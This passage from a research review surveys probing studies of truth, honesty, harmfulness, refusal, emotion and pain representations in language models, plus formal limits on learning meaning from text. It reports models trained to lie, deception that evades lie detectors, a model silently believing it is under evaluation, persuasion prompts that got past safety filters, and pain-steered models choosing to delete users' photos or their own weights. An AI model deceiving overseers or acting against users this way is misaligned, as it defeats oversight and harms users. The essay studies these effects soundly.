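If b is larger than a, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences will misclassify most negated ones. This matches what Levinstein and Herrmann found. The formula also fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for cities and for negated cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers. We would expect this pattern if early layers represented word associations and the representation gradually shifted to what the whole sentence claims.

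Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences lets it isolate g, the direction that tracks truth in both. *Truth is Universal* reports 93.8% accuracy for a linear classifier on 52 scenarios written to make a model lie. This is good evidence that probes can handle negation, though it doesn't rule out that they detect some other property that accompanies truth in both kinds of sentence.

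### Errors that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect recall. A model processes questions about a person it has learned a lot about differently from questions about someone it has learned little about. It also answers questions about the familiar person correctly more often, so a probe that detects recall can partly separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

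Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the error had come from something the model associates with the name. "Chicago" is one such error, because Obama lived there but was born in Honolulu. Llama made 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others, which depended less on the name.

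The table shows how well several signals told each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Errors from association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes do well on the other errors, but page views (bottom row) do nearly as well without using the model's hidden states, because models make these errors mostly about obscure subjects. On errors from association, the probes clearly beat page views but are still unreliable.

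The comparison is partly circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected these errors for their dependence on the name, which correct answers share. But the errors also resembled correct answers on measures they hadn't used for the selection, such as the size of the hidden states over the name.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that probes detect truth, but weaker evidence against the idea that models represent what they *treat* as true. A model that has wrongly linked Obama's birth to Chicago may treat the claim as true, in which case a probe for its beliefs should classify the claim as true. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the models would confirm these answers if asked about them separately.

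What a model treats as true also depends on what it has just read. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed affirmed or negated premises before a statement and found that they shifted the statement's position along truth directions, but so did irrelevant text. Moving a premise along such a direction partly determined where later statements fell, so the directions seem to play some role in inference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes could not reliably separate true answers from false ones, particularly when both came from the same character, and the paper calls current probes "far from reliable".

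### Is the model being honest?

Zou and colleagues looked for honesty as well as truth. They first tested chat versions of Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The answer to which the models assigned the highest probability was right 32.3% of the time on average. When the researchers instead selected answers using a truthfulness direction in the models' hidden states, they were right 56.8 to 60.7% of the time, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often knowingly give wrong answers.

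That conclusion is too strong. A model trained to predict text can favour a popular misconception because it is a likely continuation, without intending to deceive. When Zou and colleagues asked the models how true each answer was, the score rose to 47.2%, closing about half of the gap. Ravulapalli and Chadha also point out that a probe can be right where a model's answer is wrong even if the model's output scores contain the same information.

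To find a direction for honesty, they gave the model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions in new examples with over 90% accuracy, but it may have tracked the instruction rather than honesty, since the conditions differed in both. The direction did respond when the model lied about an exam grade after being given only a reason to lie, not an instruction. But it also responded when the model was answering honestly and merely mentioned that it could "say that I did better".

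In the examples Zou and colleagues tried, adding the honesty direction to a model's hidden states made its statements honest, and subtracting it made them dishonest. On TruthfulQA, adding the direction raised scores modestly, from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A stronger version, which recomputed the direction for each question from a truthful and an untruthful prompt, reached 47.9% and 54.0%.

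To test a lie detector properly, researchers need to know what the model treats as true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical working definition, counting a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Every lie under this definition follows an instruction to deceive, so the detector may again be responding to the instruction rather than to the lie.

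Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, removed that clue by training 13 models to lie. He kept only models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said, and checked that the belief carried over to new tasks. He then compared two probes, a detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers, and another model that read the written reasoning. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the models trained to lie, both probes and the probability method did much worse. Only the model that read the reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest replies. Cooney notes that it had an advantage, because he had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident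 claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### How laboratories use these readings

AI companies nevertheless rely on internal readings more than they did, though more as one source of evidence among several than as proof of what a model believes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has turned from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal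 activity directly. The team also investigates unwanted behavior after the fact, which often depends on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a similar change there.

Some newer tools examine hidden states without looking for a truth direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, in cases where it had not said so. The training does not require descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked these cases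 with other methods.

### Can a model learn truth from text alone?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a model that only predicts words can't have internal mechanisms sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. In the same way, tracking what is true could help a model predict the next word.

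Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a model could come to separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Suppose half the documents in a collection always name capitals correctly, and the other half pick each capital at random from ten cities, one of which is the right one. A model that ignored the difference would give Tokyo a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 as the capital of Japan. If the document has already named Paris as the capital of France, the probability should be about 0.92. If it has named some other city, the probability should be 0.10. A model can therefore predict better by registering whether the earlier statement was true. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text with this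 property. It first memorised individual facts, and much later came to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models were consistent with this explanation.

Word frequency alone can't produce a direction that separates true statements from false ones. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain almost the same words, and in negated sentences the more likely wording is usually the false one. To sort them correctly, a model has to combine a stored fact with the structure of the sentence. This goes well beyond recalling how B answered similar messages, as Bender and Koller's octopus does.

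But the explanation doesn't require any contact with the world. The calculation about capitals works because half the documents agree with one another, and the result would be the same if they all made the same false claim. If every document in the careful half gave Kyoto as the capital of Japan, the model would learn to group that claim with the true ones.

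## Do models represent harm and suffering?

Researchers have looked inside language models for representations of harmful requests, whose answers somebody might misuse, and of harmful events, which make somebody suffer. They have mostly studied the two separately. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm in a request may only detect that the model is about to refuse. Lie detectors have a similar problem, because they may respond to an instruction to deceive rather than to the lie.

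### Telling harmfulness apart from refusal

Researchers had usually assumed that the refusal direction mentioned in the first section also represented harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on the mistakes of Llama and Qwen chat models, because harmfulness and refusal do not coincide when a model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one.

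They recorded hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At each position they found one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked whether harmful requests that the model accepted, and harmless ones that it refused, were closer to the first cluster or the second.

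| Type of mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the hidden state therefore tends to reflect harmfulness, and a few tokens later it tends to reflect the model's decision. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later clusters might still reflect harmfulness if the model had misjudged these requests by then.

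Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what the directions represent. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, telling them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

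The result for harmfulness is good evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusals would not make a model say "Certainly". The result for refusal is harder to interpret, since "No" is also a word of refusal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction changed the answer about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", probably without making the model represent the bomb as safe. When a reader of their forum post asked about this, they replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out the words models use to refuse.

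They also used the harmfulness clusters to detect harmful requests. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, this detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content. Qwen2 had complied with these requests even though its hidden states still represented most of them as harmful.

Later studies also found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, but they disagree about the layers at which the two separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in the hidden state that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers, with a similar pattern in five model families.

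It is less clear that the harmfulness direction represents harm in general. Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more by type of risk than the refusal direction does, and a forum post on the OLMo models, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found no single direction shared by all kinds of harmful request. The post warns that such directions can reflect wording, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. The harmless requests that models wrongly refused are some evidence against this, because they presumably resembled harmful ones but still fell nearer the harmless cluster. But Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, whose training includes human decisions about what to refuse, so their results can't show what a model would learn about harm from text alone.

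### Emotions in stories that never name them

Studies of suffering look at harm from the point of view of whoever undergoes it. The experiments below concern whether models represent suffering, in the sense that a hospital chart can represent a patient's pain without being in pain. They do not settle whether a language model could suffer.

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states that represent 171 emotions. As Barenholtz describes their method, the model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so it had to convey the feeling through what characters did, said, thought and sensed. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion's stories, starting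 from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most.

The resulting directions predicted which emotion a character was feeling. Psychologists have found that people's ratings of emotions vary mainly in how pleasant the emotions are and how aroused or calm they make someone, and Claude's directions varied in similar ways. Their main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Steering the model along emotion directions changed its rates of blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sofroniew and colleagues call these representations "functional emotions" and do not imply that the model experiences them.

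Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude write a new set of 205,200 stories, and read the hidden states of the base model. The correlations were 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal, so much of the structure can come from learning to predict text. (He does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and with the full list of emotions.)

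Hollowell also looked at the vectors Gemma assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. Related emotions were already near each other, and the correlation with pleasantness was 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. A good part of the emotional structure is therefore available from the words themselves, although the layers add to it, especially for arousal.

### Why banning a word is not enough

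The ban on emotion words was meant to make the directions reflect concepts rather than vocabulary. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* also keeps emotion words out of its input texts, so that differences in activations can't come from the input. But a story about desperation still has to describe a desperate situation. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is facing arrest. Even without the word "desperate", the story is full of words that writers use near it.

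Static word embeddings capture this kind of association. For example, if "arrest" (0.6), "debts" (0.7), "begged" (0.8), "table" (0) and "window" (0) were scored along a direction for desperation, a story reduced to these five words would average 0.42. A second story reduced to "table", "window", "lake" (−0.2), "sunlight" (−0.5) and "breathed" (−0.1) would average −0.16. The averages would separate the stories even though neither list includes a word for an emotion or any information about who did what to whom.

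Barenholtz tested how well such averages work here, as he had for places and dates. The Anthropic stories are not public, so he used a smaller set covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same prompt but a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 1,300 generated texts, 493 were discarded, nearly always because they named the emotion.

On topics held out of training, the averaged vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Their accuracy in picking the right emotion from all twelve was 41 to 51%, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Even directions built only from the static vectors for the emotions' names reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80, although the stories were not allowed to use the name of the emotion they depicted.

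He then tried Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, which were written without any such ban. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. When he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

These results show that a ban on emotion words can't rule out the possibility that Claude relies on vocabulary alone. They don't show that it does, since Barenholtz could not compare Claude with static vectors on the same stories.

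### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain, a narrower target than emotion, in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They define pain broadly to include grief and humiliation, but distinguish it from fear, sadness and general unpleasantness. Their main dataset has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain and 100 controls, all ending in "I feel:". For example, "The knife slices into my finger" describes physical pain, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is a control for fear. The pain direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, after removing the main ways the controls vary.

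The direction separated pain sentences from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones. Sentences about painless injuries scored well below the pain sentences, so the direction doesn't just detect injuries.

An independent review tried simple methods such as counting keywords, which reached an AUC of at most 0.73, and concluded that words could not explain the separation. Barenholtz later ran the same sentences through static word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88, closing about half of the gap between those methods and the language models. The static vectors also gave painless injuries lower scores than painful ones.

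Another argument for a specific pain direction was its low similarity to the directions for fear and negative emotion, with average cosines of 0.12 and 0.21. But the controls included sentences about fear and negative emotion, so subtracting their average had removed much of the overlap. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared every group with the same neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The language models do have a component of pain that is distinct from fear, but Barenholtz found one in averages of static word vectors too, with almost the same change in cosines.

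After Barenholtz's analysis, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with static vectors. They agreed that the vectors separate pain from the controls (AUC 0.84 to 0.88) and looked for properties the vectors lack. The table combines the two studies.

| Test | 25 language models | Static word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against the main controls, AUC | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences, AUC | Separated in every model | 0.66 to 0.71 |
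| Cosine between pain directions from two sets of sentences | 0.61 on average | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Harm to the listener minus the speaker's own suffering | 1.03 on average | −0.44 to 0.30 |

In the third row, one set of sentences follows a rigid template and the other is more natural. The models have a similar direction for both sets, which suggests that the direction depends less on how the sentences were written. The last row comes from a test on conversations.

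### The same words aimed at someone else

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, manipulates or threatens the model, in others the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are ordinary requests and chat. They measured the model's activation along the pain direction just before the reply, in units of the typical spread across all the conversations. The hostile conversations averaged 0.43, those about users' suffering −0.60 and the ordinary ones −0.35.

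Strangely, the pain direction scored users in physical pain, such as a migraine or a kidney stone, below small talk. Their average of −1.43 was the lowest of all 21 categories, so using the direction to detect whether a person in a conversation is suffering would give the wrong answer. Scores on the fear and negative emotion directions did rise when users suffered, so the models represent the distress in some way, though the vocabulary of grief and illness might account for the rise.

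The conversations about hostility and about suffering also differ in subject matter. To control for this, the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example. In the three categories they rewrote, the average score fell from about 0.51 to 0.05, a much larger drop than for fear or negative emotion. The original and rewritten conversations are close to minimal pairs, and an average of their word vectors would barely change. They are better evidence than the original separation that the models represent who is being harmed, although users who insult themselves may also seem to be suffering.

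The direction in *The Pain Axis* may represent harm to whoever speaks next, although the paper's subtitle refers to "self-directed harm". When the researchers had the assistant say every hostile line and measured just before the user's reply, the score was 0.46, about the same as before. The score also hardly changed when the conversation gave the listener another identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Tagliabue and colleagues say these results are consistent with this reading but don't establish it, partly because the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had really taken on the characters.

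Sofroniew and colleagues used another kind of test, in which one quantity changes and the wording stays nearly the same. Averaged word vectors can't reproduce the results. If one message says that somebody has taken two painkillers and another says forty, the two averages would be almost identical, but the second situation is far more dangerous. Barenholtz expects the best evidence about the models themselves to come from tests like this and from steering.

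### Steering towards pain

Barenholtz's comparison doesn't cover steering, because an average of word vectors has no behaviour to change. But a change in tone is weak evidence by itself. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects in the expected direction in all nine models tested.

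When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the text turned to distress and then to worthlessness and failure. All 25 models followed roughly this sequence before breaking down into repetition or nonsense. However, the prompts ended in "I feel:", and the direction favours words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless", so adding it would make those words more likely even if it represented only which words go together.

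Their experiments with choices are more informative. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop automatically denying that they had feelings, then had them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model picked the harmful one.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
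| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Steering did not change the model's accuracy on factual questions, so the model was still working. The large difference between pain and sadness in the lower two rows is also hard to explain by general unpleasantness.

Still, the steered model's choices don't look like attempts to escape pain. It pressed a button that promised free relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. At half the steering strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came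 first.

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects a model's behavior when nobody adds it artificially. It is active when users insult or manipulate a model, but in 560 opportunities after 140 such conversations, the unsteered model never chose to delete the photos. Removing the direction did not clearly change how 24 of the 25 models replied to hostile users. The researchers note that those replies had shown little distress even before the removal, so there may have been nothing to change.

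## Can it be proved that meaning cannot be recovered from text?

An experiment on a language model shows what that model has learned, but a better model might learn more. A proof could limit what any model can learn from text, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. Researchers have published several formal results on this question since 2021. Some prove limits, while one shows that text contains more information about meaning than one might expect. The papers define meaning in different ways, so their results contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

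### Asking which expressions are interchangeable

Bender and Koller had conceded that the unit tests in public code might give a learner some grounding. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) turned this concession into a mathematical question. A line such as "assert x == 3" indicates that x and 3 have the same value at that point in a program. In the paper's setup, a learner can request any finite number of such facts. For each request, it names two expressions and a context (the text before and after them) and finds out whether they have the same value there. It uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make requests, then has to decide from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

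This always works if every expression has the same value in every context, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then stores that string's position in the order. "2+2" and "1+3" both lead to the same string, so the learner stores the same number for both.

The method fails for some languages in which values depend on context. The paper's example is a family of short programs. In each program, the learner can see a number n but not a second number, M. The expression leq() is True if n is less than M and False otherwise. M can be infinite, in which case leq() is always True.

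Suppose M is infinite, and the learner asks whether leq() and True are interchangeable when n is 10, 500 and 1,000. The answer is yes each time, just as it would be if M were 1,001, so the learner would build the same representations in both cases. But when n is 2,000, the two expressions are interchangeable if M is infinite and not if M is 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because the learner has to stop somewhere, and M could always be just beyond the largest number it asked about.

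The proof requires perfect answers over infinitely many numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. They also point out that their definition allows no mistakes, although we usually say people understand a language despite occasional slips. They expect a similar result for natural language but don't prove one.

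The difficulty also has little to do with text. A learner that could run finitely many of these programs and see the results would do no better, because each run shows only whether n is less than M, which the answers already showed. Proving that text teaches less than grounding would require a case that a grounded learner can solve, and neither learner can solve this one.

Real networks can learn meaning despite some dependence on context. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value. A probe could then predict with 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas had the same truth value. When the researchers changed the rules so that some negations also changed the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%, still well above the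 50% for an untrained network. The choice of training text mattered more, since accuracy was only about 50% even under the simpler rules when the text had no lines setting a formula equal to itself.

### Entailment and what people leave unsaid

One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is too. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that entailment can be worked out from the probabilities of texts alone, given certain assumptions about the people who write them.

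In the simplest version, speakers pick at random from the sentences that are true of them. Suppose a third of speakers have no cats, a third have one and a third have two. Each speaker says two sentences, possibly the same one twice, chosen from "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Only owners of two cats say "I have two cats", and each time they choose between that and "I have a cat".

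| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 1/12 |
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 1/12 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 5/12 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 1/12 |

After "I have two cats", a speaker is as likely to say "I have a cat" as to say "I have two cats" again. In this model, the two probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. The probabilities in the bottom two rows differ, so "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats". Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out which sentence entails the other without knowing what a cat is.

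People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses more realistic speakers, who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end),

where "end" means that the text stops. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself.

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Someone estimating them by counting would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, to test four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but there is little reason to expect its estimates to be accurate for text in which someone says the same thing twice.

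Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from other relations better than chance, and more accurate language models did better. But sentences entailed by earlier ones were generally more likely, whereas the theory predicted that they would be less likely.

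This is probably because people repeat themselves. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, far more than one would expect if people avoided redundancy. Reviewers repeated complaints for emphasis, and other writers summed up an argument they had just made. So the probabilities carry information about entailment, but the formula wrongly assumes that writers avoid redundancy.

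The 2022 paper also proves a more general theorem that doesn't rely on that picture. Under this theorem, any relation between the meanings of sentences can be recovered from text probabilities as long as different meanings always make some text more or less likely. The theorem doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation, or even guarantee that a computer could do it. *Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) proves that language models cannot learn entailment as formal semantics defines it. They therefore have no formal guarantee of getting entailment right, though a model could still get most ordinary cases right.

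Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a system could master it without connecting sentences about cats to actual cats. Whether that would count as knowing what the sentences mean depends on the theory of meaning, the subject of the next section.

### A ceiling on guessing what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell return to Bender and Koller's own notion of meaning, what a speaker intends on a particular occasion, and calculate how much of it the words leave open. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If M is the intended meaning, its entropy in bits is

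H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where the sum covers every possible meaning m. Four equally likely meanings give 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. If the meaning is certain, the entropy is 0.

Let U be the utterance and C the context, which includes everything else that speaker and listener share, such as who they are and what they have already said. The uncertainty that remains once the words are known has two parts:

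H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

Knowing the context removes the second part but not the first. In one of Cheng and Cotterell's examples, two people have just had dinner, and one asks in Mandarin whether the other has chewing gum. Mandarin lets the speaker drop the word "you". Suppose the words alone made "you" and "she" equally likely, and the situation made it clear that the speaker meant "you". Then H(M|U) is 1 bit and H(M|U,C) is 0, so context removes all of the uncertainty.

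Now suppose a decoder sees only the utterance, or a model's hidden states for it, and picks one of k possible meanings. Its probability p of being right can't exceed a ceiling:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1).

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the decoder is right. Because p appears on both sides of the inequality, we have to find the largest value that satisfies it. If there are five possible meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty, log₂(k − 1) is 2 and the condition becomes p ≤ 0.5 + H₂(p)/2.

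| Accuracy p | H₂(p) | 0.5 + H₂(p)/2 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.83 | At the limit |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.73 | No |

Therefore, no decoder can be right more than about 83% of the time, and even the best one may do much worse. A decoder can reach 83% only if the words make one meaning about 83% likely and the other four equally unlikely. If the words instead narrowed the five meanings down to two equally likely ones, one bit of uncertainty would still remain, but the best decoder would be right only half the time.

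The ceiling holds even for a perfect model trained on unlimited text, because a model computes its hidden states from the utterance and can't add information about the speaker that the utterance lacks. It also holds for a model trained on images, and for a person who finds the sentence on a slip of paper. The result therefore limits what anyone can infer from an utterance without its context, though Cheng and Cotterell present it as a limit on learning. A model might still learn from text how words and situations together determine what people mean, and apply this when somebody describes the situation.

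### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, each with a single pronoun that the speaker either said or dropped. They took hidden states from six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained decoders to identify the pronoun from 12 possibilities. Three of the models were trained on images as well as text. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time, and none of the decoders did much better. The estimated ceiling was 93 or 94% (the paper gives both figures).

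These percentages are high because speakers said the pronoun in 79.7% of the lines. If a decoder gets all of those lines right, an overall accuracy of 85% means it identifies only about 26% of the dropped pronouns, while the ceiling would allow 66 to 70%.

But that ceiling may be too low. Cheng and Cotterell list only 13 possible forms for an utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun. They appear to have calculated the ceiling from these forms alone, which would ignore clues in the rest of the sentence. For example, if a line thanks somebody for a gift, its missing subject is probably "I".

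The other test used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other picks it out. The decoder received only the description and had to estimate the colour in a space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and every model fell below it. Words like "purple" cover a wide range of shades, so the description alone can't identify the exact shade.

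The human listeners picked the right chip in all these rounds because they could see the choices. A text model would have the same choices if the prompt listed the three colours as numbers. Long texts often include this kind of context. A novel contains information about who is speaking and what has just happened, and a chat log contains the earlier messages, which count as context under Cheng and Cotterell's definition. Their theorem also allows a decoder to do very well when the words alone carry most of the meaning. They suggest this may explain some of the successes of text-only models.

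They acknowledge that decodability is only a weak sense of representation, so a low ceiling on decoding accuracy can be evidence that a model doesn't represent the speaker's intention, but high accuracy can't establish that it does.

### A moral verdict on one line or on a whole story

The same calculation applies to moral judgment if M stands for a fully informed person's verdict instead of a speaker's intention. Suppose a model reads only that a man smuggled medicine across a border. If informed people would condemn 60% of the cases that fit this description and excuse the other 40%, the model can't be right more than 60% of the time, and neither can a human who reads only the description.

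The early work on BERT used phrases as short as "helping a thief", without saying what the thief needed help with. When a model's judgment of such a phrase differs from survey responses, the cause may be different assumptions about the details rather than different standards. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that asks about the missing details, and reports that the first two questions generally capture the context that matters most to the decision.

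Context also changes what people think of an act. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, placed each of six kinds of act, such as stealing and euthanasia, in 50 different situations and asked 101 people whether they blamed the person, supported the person or felt neutral. Some disagreement remains even when everyone reads the same description. About 59% of answers supported a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, while 18% blamed the farmer. A model predicting one randomly chosen answer about this case could be right at most about 59% of the time. *Scruples* (2020) makes a similar point about longer, real-life anecdotes and estimates the best score any system could achieve when the people labelling them disagree.

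Text can supply much of the missing context, and models respond to it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas with added details. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, some vividly described the victims' suffering, and others replaced strangers with family. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were about 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family ties, whereas most models responded most to benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers in the same cases.

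A fuller story makes a better judgment possible, but a model may still judge much worse than the story allows. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made small changes to personal stories and checked whether four models changed their verdicts. Adding that everyone the narrator had talked to approved of the narrator's actions changed 9.1% of verdicts, while adding that the weather had been unusually warm changed 8.1%. Much of this instability is therefore not caused by missing moral context.

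## When does internal structure count as meaning?

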